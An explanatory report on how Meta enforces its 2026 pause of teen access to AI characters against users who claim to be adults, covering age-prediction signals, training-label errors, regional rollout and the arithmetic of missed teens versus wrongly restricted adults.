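# Enforcing Meta's 2026 Teen AI Character Pause on Users Who Claim to Be Adults

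## The January 2026 pause and the people it covers

Meta announced on 23 January 2026 that it was "temporarily pausing" teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide. AI characters are chatbots with distinct personas, such as a cooking coach or an encouraging dog, that people message inside Meta's apps. The pause covers everyone who gave Meta a teen birthday, as well as "people who claim to be adults but who ...". Meta identifies this second group with age prediction, software that infers a user's age band from information such as their activity and connections.

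Meta announced the pause in an update to a three-month-old blog post, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had promised parents new controls over their teenagers' chats with AI characters. Meta said teens would lose access to the characters "across our apps", starting "in the coming weeks", until "the updated experience is ready". It gave no exact start or end date and did not list the apps. Oreskovic reported in *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters* (2026) that adults would keep their access.

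### Characters and the assistant

In July 2024 Meta opened AI Studio, which let people in the United States make a chatbot by choosing its name, personality, tone, avatar and tagline (Meta, 2024). They could keep the character private, share it with followers, or let strangers find it on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. Early characters included a chef's guide to local dining customs and Sammy The Stress Ball, which a meme creator built to help people through a bad day at work. Instagram creators could also set up an AI version of themselves to answer fans' messages.

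Meta AI, a general-purpose assistant that Meta runs, is a separate product from the AI characters and has no user-made persona. Teens can still use it during the pause, with default protections. Meta explained in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) that it trains the assistant, for example, not to engage in sexual or romantic conversation with teens or give them recipes for alcoholic drinks. The pause therefore restricts teens by product rather than by topic. A 15-year-old can still ask Meta AI which camera lens to buy, but cannot ask What Lens Bro, a character that a photographer made for that purpose.

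Meta already restricted teens' access to the characters before January. In their October 2025 post, Mosseri and Wang described a "limited group" of characters that teens could use, on subjects like education, sports and hobbies but not romance. Meta also designed the characters to avoid age-inappropriate discussion of self-harm, suicide and disordered eating with teens. Parents could see whether their teenager was chatting with characters and could limit total time in an app to as little as 15 minutes a day.

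An earlier restriction relied on the birthdays people gave at sign-up. In 2025, reporters at 404 Media tried to open AI Studio from several accounts with minors' birthdays and got an error page each time, while accounts with adult birthdays got in. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors From Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* therefore shows how Meta treated the birthdays people gave, but not whether it would have blocked a 15-year-old who had entered an adult one.

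### Meta's reason

Meta spokesperson Sophie Vogel explained the pause to The Verge, in a report that Ammon News reprinted as *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*. She said the company had begun work on a new version of the characters after promising parental controls in October, and did not want to end up "building the parental controls twice", once for the old characters and once for the new. She added that the new version would include the controls when it reached teens. None of the promised character controls had rolled out by the day of the announcement, and Engadget corrected its report, *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026), on this point.

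Accounts of the new version differ a little. Vogel described one new version for both adults and teens, while *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) summarised a TechCrunch report of a special version for teens that would stick to education, sport and hobbies. Meta had already limited teens to those subjects in October 2025. If the TechCrunch report is right, the main change for teens would be the parental controls, which fits Vogel's explanation.

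Her explanation accounts for the missing controls better than for the block. Meta had kept a limited group of characters open since October and could have continued to do so while it built the new version. Other pressures probably contributed. Engadget recalled press reports of sexual conversations between character chatbots and underage users, and Character.AI, a rival chatbot company, had announced its own ban on teens the previous autumn. Child-safety trials against Meta were also about to begin in New Mexico and Los Angeles, with the Los Angeles trial due the following week, according to the Associated Press in *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026).

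### Four groups of users

Whether the pause applies to a person depends on their true age and their stated age, which is the age implied by the birthday they entered. Together, these two ages divide people into four groups.

| True age | Stated age | What the pause does |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 17 | Under 18 | Blocks the characters on the birthday alone |
| 18 or over | Under 18 | Blocks the characters on the birthday alone, although the user is an adult |
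| 13 to 17 | 18 or over | Blocks the characters only if Meta suspects the user is a teen |
| 18 or over | 18 or over | Leaves the characters open unless Meta wrongly suspects the user is a teen |

Children under 13 are not part of this scheme because Meta's policy is to find and remove their accounts. Meta (2026) restated that policy in August when it announced a settlement with state attorneys general.

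Enforcement is simple when a user's stated age is under 18. Meta compares the birthday with today's date and blocks access to the AI characters. The pause also applies to a 30-year-old who entered a teen birth year by mistake at sign-up, since Meta wrote that it covers "anyone who has given us a teen birthday". She might try to correct her birthday, but a 15-year-old might make the same change, so Meta has to decide whether to believe the new date.

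That decision is the hard part of the pause, and it arises only for adult claimants, the users who give their age as 18 or over, whatever their true age. A 15-year-old and a 25-year-old may both have entered 1 January 2001 as their birthday, but Meta wants to cut off only the 15-year-old. If Meta believed every adult birthday, the pause would apply only to teenagers who had told the truth about their age. If it believed none, adults would lose a product that Meta has said they may keep.

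Anything in between requires Meta to guess whether each user is a teen or an adult, which can lead to two kinds of error. Meta can treat a user aged 13 to 17 as an adult (a missed teen) or treat a user aged 18 or over as a teen (a wrongly restricted adult).

The pause could also increase the number of teens who claim to be adults, because a teenager who loses the characters after giving a real birthday has a reason to open a second account with a false one. Mosseri and Wang wrote in October 2025 that teens "may try to get around these protections". Meta does not appear to have published how many teens have opened such accounts since the pause began.

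### Ways of establishing an age

Age assurance means any method a service can use to establish a user's age or age band. The simplest is to ask. When a new user enters 4 March 2004 as her date of birth and the service accepts it without checking, the age calculated from that date is her stated age.

Age prediction works without requesting anything from the user. If a user's stated age is 22 but she keeps posting about her tenth-grade exams, the software may classify her as probably under 18 without her knowing that it has run.

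Facial age estimation needs her cooperation. She records a short video selfie, and a program estimates from her face that she is, say, about 16. Age verification checks a document or record, as when she photographs her driving licence and the service reads the date of birth. A licence can be borrowed or forged, but if it is genuine and hers, it gives her exact age. The other two methods give only an estimate, and somebody has to decide how confident the estimate must be before the service acts on it.

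In its January announcement, Meta named only two methods of identifying teens, the birthday a user gives and age prediction. It did not mention selfies or identity documents, or explain how an adult flagged by the software as a possible teen could get the characters back.

Meta's age prediction predates the January pause. Mosseri and Wang wrote in October 2025 that Meta was using AI to place suspected teens under its teen protections "even if they tell us they're adults". Suspected teens were supposed to get the limited group of AI characters until the pause, under which they get none.

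In its August 2026 release, Meta promised to strengthen the technology that identifies accounts of 13-to-17-year-olds, including those with an adult birthday. It also argued that app stores should give developers verified ages, and said it would keep pressing for laws to require this. Such a law would move much of the checking from Meta to the companies that run the stores. It would also give Meta more reliable evidence of age than a typed birthday, at least where the app-store account holder is the person using the app. The release contains nothing specific to AI characters.

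### The pause in December 2026

The pause is very probably still in effect. There is no known notice from Meta ending it, and no known report of new characters for teens, more than ten months after the company called it temporary.

The best evidence that the pause took effect is a help page for parents that was current in June 2026, Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. Meta stated there that teens "can only chat with Meta AI and not AI characters", and that it had removed the entry points to AI Studio for users under 18. These statements appear under a heading about Teen Accounts, the restricted setting for users Meta takes to be 13 to 17. That heading would cover users who claim to be adults but whom Meta has already moved into Teen Accounts. Meta did not mention users it suspects are teens but has not moved, so the January announcement remains the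 main evidence for them.

In a notice of 10 August 2026, Meta ended the creation and editing of AI characters for everyone, including adults, to concentrate on a "next generation of experiences" powered by Muse Spark, its newer AI model. Existing characters and chats stayed active, so the teen pause still applies to them, and Meta was moving them to its latest model infrastructure. Meta did not say in the notice whether the next generation includes the version it had promised teens in January.

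In October 2026, Meta launched Waddle World, an app in which children raise a virtual pet (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids*). The app is separate from the paused AI characters and does not bring them back.

Parental controls, meanwhile, have arrived in stages, all of them for the assistant:

- In April, with *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), Meta began showing supervising parents the topics their teenager had raised with Meta AI over the past seven days, without the messages themselves.
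- In July it added alerts for parents whose teenager discusses suicide or self-harm with Meta AI, at first in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. It also extended Limited Content, a stricter setting that parents can choose, to conversations with the assistant.
- On 5 October it brought the seven-day topic list and Limited Content to the separate Meta AI app, as Hutchinson reported in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) described these tools as global.

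Meta has delivered only part of its October 2025 plan. Mosseri and Wang had promised that parents could turn off one-on-one chats with characters, block particular characters, and see the topics their teenagers discussed with characters and with the assistant. Parents can now see the topics discussed with the assistant. The other controls have no use while teenagers can't chat with characters, and Meta has given no date for them.

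For the July alerts, software flags a conversation and a person reviews it. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent, accepting that some alerts will be needless. Meta rarely says openly which mistake it would rather make, and in January it did not say whether it would accept wrongly suspecting some adults of being teenagers.

All these tools depend on a parent supervising an account that Meta treats as a teenager's. If a 15-year-old gives a false adult birthday and Meta does not detect it, the teenager keeps access to the AI characters and the parental controls do not apply.

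## How Meta infers that a self-declared adult is a teenager

Meta has to use other information from an account to identify a teenager who gave an adult birthday. Its software combines this information into a score, and Meta treats users who score above a threshold as teens.

The most detailed description of this process is Meta's (2022) engineering account of its "adult classifier", a model that sorts users into adults (18 and over) and teens (13 to 17). A year earlier, *How Do We Know Someone Is Old Enough to Use Our Apps?* (Diwanji, 2021), by Meta's then vice-president of youth products, described technology that estimated whether someone was over or under 18. Meta has since added countries and kinds of evidence, but it does not appear to have published a comparable account of its current system. The details from 2021 and 2022 therefore describe an earlier system, though the order of the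 steps should still be right, because any classifier that learns from examples needs them.

### From clues to a changed account

A 15-year-old who joined Instagram with a birthday of 1 January 2001 would be listed as 25 in 2026. The software starts from signals, which are facts about her account that tend to differ between teens and adults. In 2022 Meta said these included when a person opened the account and how they interacted with other profiles and content, since people of similar ages tend to interact with content in similar ways. Meta looked for signals that worked across countries and reviewed whether each new one justified the data it required.

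Engineers have to train the model before it can score her account. They collect many accounts whose owners' ages they think they know, label each one "teen" or "adult", and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. If accounts labeled "teen" follow exam-revision pages far more often than accounts labeled "adult", following such a page will raise a user's score.

A score of this kind is usually a probability. Meta has not published how it calculates its own, but a simple calculation with invented figures shows how such a score can combine evidence. Suppose 5% of users who claim to be adults are teens, so the odds that any one of them is a teen are 1 to 19. Suppose also that teens are four times as likely as adults to follow revision pages, and six times as likely to be inactive on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. If the two habits are independent among teens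 and among adults, the odds that an account with both belongs to a teen are 24 to 19, a probability of about 56%. The probability would be 17% based on the revision pages alone and 24% based on the weekday inactivity alone.

Meta would act on this account if its threshold were 50% but not if it were 90%. Meta has not disclosed its threshold. With a lower one, it would catch more teens but also mistake more adults for teens.

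When an Instagram user scores above the threshold, Meta switches on Teen Account settings. *Instagram Expands AI Age Estimation to Teen Accounts Worldwide* (Qureshi, 2026) lists limits on who can message the user, a filter on sensitive content, screen time reminders and a sleep mode that mutes notifications overnight. *Working With Parents and New Technology to Enroll More Teens* (Meta, 2025) shows an in-app prompt that asks the user to review her updated safety settings, and Meta promises there an option to change them if it has made a mistake. Under the pause, a suspected teen also loses access to the AI characters. Meta has not explained whether it uses the same score and threshold for the pause as for Teen Accounts.

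Meta regularly reruns the classifier on recent activity, so the result can change. The software might miss the 15-year-old in March and flag her in June, after she has posted more. Meta does not appear to have published a rule for when a flagged teenager with a false birthday turns 18. Teenagers who gave their real birthday leave the teen group automatically when they turn 18, but for her Meta has only an estimated age band, which does not give an exact date.

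### What the clues reveal and when they mislead

Some clues state an age outright, such as Diwanji's examples of "Happy 21st Bday!" and "Happy Quinceañera", a greeting for a girl's fifteenth birthday in much of Latin America. These greetings are good evidence because they come from friends and relatives, who usually know the user's age, rather than from the user herself. But the software can mistake whom a greeting is for. If a mother posts a picture of a cake with the words "Happy 15th, Mia!" and thirty relatives reply with similar greetings, the software may infer that the mother is turning fifteen.

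Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) also describes software that looks for mentions of school grades in posts, comments, bios and captions. Someone who writes about starting tenth grade is probably about 15, but could also be a tenth-grade teacher or the parent of a tenth grader. Grade names also differ between countries, so the software has to identify which school system the writer means.

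Diwanji described another check, in which Meta copies a user's birthday from one of its apps to another when the user links the accounts. This can reveal a teenager's age on Instagram if she gave Facebook her real birthday. But if she gave Facebook a false one, Meta copies the false date to Instagram, and matching birthdays on the two accounts are not evidence that the date is right.

Behaviour is weaker evidence of age, but there is much more of it. According to PhoneArena, Meta product director Allison Hartnett said the signals include the accounts a user follows and the content they regularly interact with. Social Media Today also includes the user's followers. *Amid legal battles, social media companies are trying harder ...* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the posts that people like, comment on or linger over, their friends, and the times of day when they log in.

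A user's friends help indicate age because schools group children by age, so a 15-year-old's contacts tend to be 14 to 16. They suggest the wrong age for a football coach whose contacts are mostly his players, and for a teenager who spends her time in an online community of adults. Likes and follows also help because tastes differ by age group, but plenty of adults enjoy music and games that are popular with teenagers.

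Login times can indicate age because most teenagers are in class on weekdays. Ortutay's example was a user who is offline during school hours and is therefore likely to be of school age. But a nurse on day shifts or a warehouse worker who leaves his phone in a locker has the same pattern, and this method would miss a teenager who uses the app in class. The pattern also disappears during summer break, when teenagers have no classes.

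The age of an account can help show that its user is an adult, but it is little help in identifying teenagers, because people of any age can open a new account. Someone who is 17 in 2026 was about three in 2012, so an account created in 2012 almost certainly belongs to an adult, unless its owner has passed it on.

Accounts with little activity are the hardest to judge. A user who never posts leaves no text to search and collects few birthday greetings, though the accounts she follows and the posts she lingers on still provide some evidence. A new account lacks even that. Meta recognised the problem in 2022, when it separately checked how well the classifier performed for people new to the platform. The problem matters for the pause because a second account opened to get around the block has no history.

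A 23-year-old teacher is hard to classify for a different reason, because her job may lead her to follow revision pages, write about tenth grade and go offline during lessons. In the worked example, two clues raised the probability from 5% to 56% on the assumption that they were independent. The teacher's clues all come from her job, so each further clue should add little. A model can learn this if its training data contains enough correctly labeled young teachers, but few Instagram accounts belong to young teachers.

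### When the training labels are wrong

The easiest training labels to get are the birthdays people typed at sign-up, because Meta has one for every account. But these are the birthdays the system is meant to check. If Meta trained on them uncritically, the 15-year-old with the 2001 birthday would be labeled an adult in the training data.

A little algebra shows what this does to the scores. Let *p* be the true probability that an account with a certain pattern of activity belongs to a teen, and let *r* be the share of teens who give an adult birthday. If adults never claim to be teens, and if teens with different patterns of activity are equally likely to lie, the probability that such an account carries a teen label is

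(1 − *r*) × *p*

A model that fits these labels perfectly will output this smaller number. If 40% of teens lie, an account that is 90% likely to be a teen's scores only 54%. This error is fairly easy to correct because every score shrinks by the same proportion. The accounts stay in the right order, and engineers who know roughly how many teens lie can lower the threshold to match.

Some teens have more reason to lie about their age than others. Suppose that 80% of the teens who follow nightlife and dating pages give an adult birthday. An account that follows these pages and has the same 90% true probability of belonging to a teen would then score 18%, lower than many real adults' accounts, because the false labels have trained the model to treat an interest in nightlife as a sign of adulthood. The teens it misses are the ones most practised at claiming to be older, and lowering the threshold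 enough to catch them would also flag large numbers of adults.

Meta did not say in its 2022 account where its training labels came from. Diwanji wrote that Meta trained the technology on several signals, including the ages in birthday messages, which suggests that Meta did not rely only on the birthdays users entered.

To test the classifier, Meta's staff removed identifying details from posts that were strong evidence of age, such as birthday posts, and gave them to reviewers, who labelled each author an adult or a teen. Meta compared the classifier's predictions with these labels every time it retrained the model. Because the reviewers judged age from the post rather than from the birthday the user had entered, the comparison could reveal errors the model had learned from false birthdays. Engineers could also train the model on such labels, although Meta did not report doing so.

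Human review doesn't work well for users who post nothing, and those who post about their birthdays are not a random sample. Meta wrote that it had a framework for keeping the test set representative, but did not describe it. If the classifier reads birthday messages and the reviewers also judge age from birthday posts, the test set will contain an unusually large share of easy accounts, and the classifier will look more accurate than it is for everyone else.

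Review is also slow. Meta needed reviewers fluent in each language and wrote that collecting enough labels for a representative test set could take years. In 2022, it evaluated the classifier in each new country before using it there. Meta has not said publicly whether it had finished such a test set for every country by its worldwide rollout in November 2026.

Verified ages would be better labels than a reviewer's judgement. Meta obtains some when users prove their age with an identity document. It has also begun to receive age ranges from Apple in Australia. Parents there can choose to have the app store confirm a teenager's age, and Apple passes the range to developers when the teenager downloads an app, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide* (2026). Meta has not announced that it trains on either source.

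These labels would also need careful handling, because the people who supply them are not representative of all users. Those who prove their age after a flag don't include any teenagers the software missed. Families who opt in to Apple's check are probably more careful than average about ages online. Meta could reduce this bias by asking a random sample of users who claim to be adults to verify their ages, though some would refuse, and teenagers would have the most reason to.

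### Separate systems for children and for teens

Meta runs one system to find children under 13 and another, the only one that matters for the pause, to find teens aged 13 to 17. If Meta suspects that a user is under 13, it deactivates the account and deletes it unless the user proves that she is old enough. If it suspects that a user is between 13 and 17, it lets her keep the account but applies teen settings.

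Meta's systems for identifying teenagers and for finding younger children have a common origin. In 2021, Diwanji wrote that Meta, which estimated whether users were over or under 18, was building "similar technology" to find and remove younger children. In its August 2026 release on the settlement with state attorneys general, Meta promised improvements to each system separately.

News reports often confuse Meta's detection of teenagers with its detection of children under 13, partly because of the word "underage". Meta uses it only for children under 13, while most readers would also apply it to a 15-year-old. DW used the word in Meta's sense in May 2026 when it warned that a birthday photo with too few candles could get the account of a child under 13 blocked.

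Meta has not published a current list of the signals used by the system behind the pause. Its May 2026 post mentions birthday celebrations and school grades only in the part about under-13s. For teenagers, Meta says only that it estimates age from people's activity and reviews reports from users. It probably uses the birthday and school clues for teenagers too. Ortutay attributed them to Instagram's age checks in general, and the 21st-birthday greeting Diwanji mentioned was a clue to whether a user was over 18, not 13. It would also be odd for Meta to ignore a caption about tenth grade when looking for 15-year-olds.

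### Visual analysis and the July correction

In the same post of 5 May 2026, Meta announced that its software would also scan photos and videos for signs of a person's age. Meta said this would help it find children under 13, especially on accounts with little text, and at first offered it only in "select countries". PPC Land's *Meta's AI can now spot underage users by their bone structure* (2026) noted that the announcement came days after the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Instagram and Facebook were failing to keep out children under 13.

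Visual analysis uses pictures that people posted for other reasons, which creates problems that facial age estimation from a selfie does not have. The child in a photo may be the user's daughter, the photo may be ten years old or show a whole class, and many accounts contain only landscapes and food. It is also much easier to tell an 11-year-old from a 25-year-old by appearance than a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, so the technique should be weaker for finding older teens than for finding children.

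Meta has changed its explanation of what the software looks at. Meta's *Strengthening Teen Accounts With New Safety Updates on Instagram and Facebook* (2026), a June post for India, gives "height or bone structure" as examples of visual cues. Ortutay quoted the same words from a Meta blog post, and PPC Land mentioned bone structure in a May headline. The current version of Meta's May post does not include the phrase and instead compares the software to a person who spots visual cues in a photo.

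On 31 July 2026 Meta added a correction to the May post, stating that its AI "does not use biometric data to identify whether a person is underage", does not create "facial fingerprints" and does not identify who is in a photo. Meta said it had trained the software to recognise general visual patterns suggesting that someone in the picture is underage.

Meta presented this as a clarification and did not announce any change to the software. It had already written in May that the technique was not facial recognition. The correction adds a broader claim about biometric data, which some privacy laws define to include measurements of the face. That may be why Meta dropped the reference to bone structure, but it gave no reason. A model can respond to height or facial proportions without being programmed to measure them, so the correction does not show which features of a picture affect the result.

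It is uncertain whether visual analysis now also helps to find 13-to-17-year-olds. Meta announced on 9 November 2026 that it was extending the teen system on Instagram worldwide. Qureshi wrote that this system analyses account signals and behaviour, and EconoTimes did not mention photos. Daily Pioneer's *Meta expands AI age checks on Instagram to identify teenagers worldwide* (2026) mentioned "contextual and visual clues", but its summary referred to "underage accounts", the phrase Meta uses for children under 13. Meta may have extended visual analysis to teens, or the newspaper may have confused the teen system with the one for children under 13. The evidence is too weak to include posted photos among the known signals for enforcing the pause.

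### Coverage before and after the pause

In January 2026, Meta announced that the pause would apply worldwide. At the time, it was moving suspected teens who claimed to be adults into Teen Accounts in only four countries. It extended this practice to the rest in stages.

| Date | App | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2025 | Instagram | Meta begins testing in the United States |
| 21 September 2025 | Instagram | Meta extends testing to the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia |
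| 23 January 2026 | Meta's apps | Meta announces the pause on AI characters, worldwide |
| 5 May 2026 | Instagram | Meta announces expansion to the 27 EU countries and Brazil |
| 5 May 2026 | Facebook | Meta announces expansion to the United States |
| June 2026 | Facebook | Planned start in the United Kingdom and the EU |
| 9 November 2026 | Instagram | Meta announces worldwide expansion |
| Later in 2026 | Threads | Planned start of a worldwide rollout |

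Meta expanded the system to the EU and Brazil more than three months after announcing the pause, and to Instagram users everywhere else more than nine months after the announcement. Qureshi wrote that until November the detection had operated only in select regions. EconoTimes reported that Meta expected the final expansion to bring millions more teens under Teen Account settings, so Meta evidently believed that many teenagers with adult birthdays had been outside them.

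Meta may have enforced the pause unevenly across countries for most of 2026. If it relied on the same system that it used for Teen Accounts, a 15-year-old in India who had given an adult birthday would have kept the characters until November, while one in Canada risked losing them early in the year.

Meta may have been able to estimate ages in India in January without yet moving anyone there into a Teen Account. Its 2022 adult classifier already served other purposes, such as keeping teens out of Facebook Dating, and Meta was planning to take it to more countries. Mosseri and Wang's January update to their post supports this reading a little, because it applies the pause to suspected teens "globally" and makes no exception for countries where the technology was not running.

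The inference is still probably right, at least for the first months. Meta introduced the Teen Account system country by country and described it in 2025 as a test, which suggests that it was not ready to act on its estimates everywhere. If Meta had a worldwide list of suspected teens in January, it is hard to see why it would have blocked them from AI characters but left their accounts open to messages from strangers until November. Checking whether known teenagers who gave adult birthdates could still open an AI character outside the first four countries would settle the matter, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

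## Two kinds of error and how to count them

Testing known teenagers whose accounts list adult birthdays would show how many could still open an AI character, but not how many adults had lost access by mistake. Meta could get a perfect score on such a test by blocking everyone. Judging the pause requires a figure for each kind of error and an estimate of how many users who claim to be adults are actually teens.

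### One million adult claimants

Suppose 1,000,000 users of a service claim to be adults and 5% of them are really teens, which makes 50,000 teens and 950,000 adults. The service's software flags every account that scores above the threshold, which misses 12% of the teens and wrongly flags 1% of the adults. These figures are assumptions, not measurements of Meta's system.

The service then catches 44,000 teens, misses 6,000 and wrongly restricts 9,500 adults.

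| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Teens ÷ all adult claimants | 50,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 5% |
| Miss rate | Missed teens ÷ all teens | 6,000 ÷ 50,000 = 12% |
| False alarm rate | Wrongly restricted adults ÷ all adults | 9,500 ÷ 950,000 = 1% |
| Precision | Flagged teens ÷ everyone flagged | 44,000 ÷ 53,500 = about 82% |

The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged users who are adults. In the example, the 9,500 adults who lose the characters are 1% of all adults but 18% of everyone who loses them.

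Overall accuracy is less useful than any of these. The service in the example correctly classifies 98.5% of the users who claim to be adults. If it flagged nobody, it would still classify 95% of them correctly, but it would miss every teen.

### How the base rate changes precision

Write *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. Then

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

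Adults outnumber teens by 19 to 1 in the example, so a small change in *f* greatly changes how many adults the service restricts. If the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 5%, the service still catches 44,000 teens but restricts 47,500 adults. Precision falls to about 48%, which means just over half of the people it restricts are adults.

Precision also falls when there are fewer teens to find, even if the software's error rates stay the same. With a base rate of 2% and the original error rates, the service catches 17,600 teens and restricts 9,800 adults, for a precision of about 64%. A company could therefore report different precision in two countries simply because teenagers lie about their age more often in one of them.

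Precision also falls when a service checks its users repeatedly, as Meta does. After the first pass, only 6,000 teens remain among the 946,500 unflagged accounts, a base rate of 0.6%. A second, independent check with the same error rates would find 5,280 of them and restrict another 9,405 adults, so its precision would be only 36%. Real reruns are not independent, because an adult whose habits resemble a teen's will probably have been flagged on the first pass. But each rerun still gives some adults a new chance of being wrongly flagged.

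Pass rates have a similar weakness, because a service that checks mostly adults will have a high pass rate even if its method is poor. *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), by the UK's online safety regulator Ofcom, gives results from selfie, document and similar checks on a sample of UK services. On average, 57.8% of the users who completed a check passed as adults. Ofcom warned that the large differences in pass rates between types of service probably reflected who was taking the checks as well as how well the checks worked.

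### How many teens have adult birthdays

The main survey evidence on false birthdays is Ofcom's *Children's User Age Wave 3*. In August 2024 the polling company YouGov questioned 1,709 social media users aged 8 to 17 for Ofcom, which then estimated the age implied by each child's profiles. Among 13-to-17-year-olds with their own profile, 27% had an adult age on at least one service. The share was lower on Instagram alone and on Facebook alone.

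| True age | Adult age on at least one service | On Instagram | On Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 15 | 26% | 19% | 17% |
| 16 to 17 | 28% | 17% | 24% |

Each Instagram or Facebook figure rests on between 146 and 263 respondents, so differences of a few points may be chance.

Many of these teenagers may never have claimed to be 18. As Ofcom explained when it published an earlier pilot, a child who joins with a false birthday continues to appear older than she is by the same number of years. A 10-year-old who says she is 13 in order to join will appear to be 18 when she is 15. She then counts as an adult claimant, though she may have forgotten the birthday she entered.

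Ofcom treated its results as minimum estimates because children may not admit to giving a false birthday, or may not remember doing so. For about 20% of the sample, Ofcom had to work out the profile's age by assuming that the child had given their age as 13 when they joined.

Even a perfect version of this survey would not give the base rate. Ofcom measured the share of teens who appear to be adults, whereas the base rate is the share of apparent adults who are teens. Getting from one to the other requires knowing how many teens and adults use the service. If *r* is the share of teens with an adult birthday and *t* is the share of all accounts that belong to teens, then

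base rate = *rt* ÷ (*rt* + 1 − *t*)

This assumes that no adult claims to be a teen and that nobody under 13 has an account. If *r* is 18%, midway between Ofcom's two Instagram figures, a service with a million accounts, 10% of them teens', would have 18,000 teens' accounts among the 918,000 whose users claim to be adults, a base rate of 2%. If teens had 25% of the accounts, the same *r* would give a base rate of 5.7%, so the survey result alone doesn't determine the base rate.

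The survey differs in other ways from the figure Meta would need. Ofcom counted British children rather than accounts worldwide, and 23% of the 16-to-17-year-olds with an Instagram profile had more than one. It also found that 21% of 8-to-12-year-olds with an Instagram profile had an adult age on it. Those children are adult claimants too, although Meta's policy is to remove them rather than just block their access to the characters. Meta has also already moved many suspected teens into Teen Accounts, which should leave fewer teens among the adult claimants it has not flagged.

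The survey also predates the pause, so it cannot show whether losing access to the characters led more teenagers to claim to be adults. Ofcom later cancelled *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5* after concluding that its method was "no longer feasible".

### Which teens belong in the miss rate

Suppose 1,000 teens use a service, of whom 800 state their true age and 200 claim to be adults. The service blocks the 800 based on the birthdays they gave. Its software identifies 100 of the other 200 as teens and treats the remaining 100 as adults. The overall miss rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%, but the miss rate among teens who claimed to be adults is 100 out of 200, or 50%.

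Both figures are correct. The overall rate measures how much of the teenage population still has access, which may matter most to a parent or regulator. But it counts 800 teenagers who told the truth as successes for the software, so the 50% is the relevant figure for judging how well Meta enforces the pause on users who claim to be adults.

The two are linked by a simple formula:

overall miss rate = share of teens who claim to be adults × miss rate among those teens

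So the overall miss rate can change even when the software doesn't. If 300 of the 1,000 teens claimed to be adults and the software still missed half of them, the overall rate would rise to 15%. If 18% of teens gave adult birthdays, a service that believed every birthday and had no age prediction would miss 18% of teens overall, and a company could present that as catching 82%.

The 12% miss rate in the million-account example covers only teens who claim to be adults. If one teen in five makes that claim, the miss rate among all teens is 2.4%. Any published miss rate is hard to interpret until the publisher says which teens it counted.

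### Two meanings of "false positive"

An engineer who builds software to find teenagers would normally call a flagged account a positive, so a false positive would be an adult flagged by mistake. Ofcom reverses the terms in the glossary to its 2026 report, where a false positive is a child whom a service wrongly classifies as an adult, and a false negative is an adult wrongly classified as a child.

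Ofcom's usage makes sense for a check that people pass by being old enough. The August 2026 consent judgment on Meta's settlement with state attorneys general follows the same usage and calls the miss rate the "U18 False Positive Rate". Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* also uses it, reporting the state's limits on false positives as percentages of minors.

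In the million-account example, a "false positive rate of 1%" could mean 500 missed teens or 9,500 wrongly restricted adults, depending on which error counts as a false positive.

To avoid this confusion, Winecoff and Cooper's guide for policymakers, *Age Assurance Rules* (2026), uses "false acceptance" for letting in someone who is too young and "false rejection" for turning away someone who is old enough. Those terms are clearer, but their meaning still depends on what people are trying to get. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) covers people who pretend to be under 5 to avoid biometric checks and others who pretend to be over 60 to claim benefits. A false acceptance is someone too old in the first case and too young in the second. The terms "missed teen" and "wrongly restricted adult" avoid this ambiguity.

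### Setting the threshold by cost

The error rates describe the results of a threshold, but where to set the threshold depends on how bad each error is.

Let *p* be the probability that an account belongs to a teen. Let C_teen be the cost of missing a teen and C_adult the cost of wrongly restricting an adult. If the service leaves the account alone, its expected cost is *p* × C_teen. If it blocks the account, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_adult. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

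(1 − *p*) × C_adult < *p* × C_teen

Adding *p* × C_adult to both sides and dividing by the sum of the costs gives the rule:

flag when *p* > C_adult ÷ (C_adult + C_teen)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so they need no unit. If missing a teen is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1. Ten accounts that each score 0.1 should contain one teen and nine adults. Blocking all ten restricts nine adults, which is as bad as leaving them all unblocked and missing one teen.

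To illustrate the rule, suppose that of the million accounts whose users claim to be adults, the software gives 40,000 a 95% probability of belonging to a teen, 13,500 a 44% probability, 25,000 an 8% probability, and the rest less than 1%. These figures are also invented, and they imply the same 50,000 teens as before. The last column counts each restricted adult as 1 and each missed teen as 9.

| Threshold | Teens missed | Adults restricted | Precision | Total cost |
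|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12,000 | 2,000 | 95% | 110,000 |
| 10% | 6,000 | 9,500 | 82% | 63,500 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 32,500 | 59% | 68,500 |

The 10% threshold gives the lowest weighted error total, as the rule predicts. Its precision is 82%, meaning that 82% of the people it flags are teens, rather than only one in ten, because most flagged accounts score far above the threshold. If the two errors had equal weight, the 50% threshold would give the lowest total, 14,000.

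The rule also works in reverse, so a service's threshold shows how it weighs the two errors. A service that waits until it is 90% sure a user is a teen before blocking them is acting as if restricting an adult were nine times as bad as missing a teen, even if its managers have never said so or would disagree.

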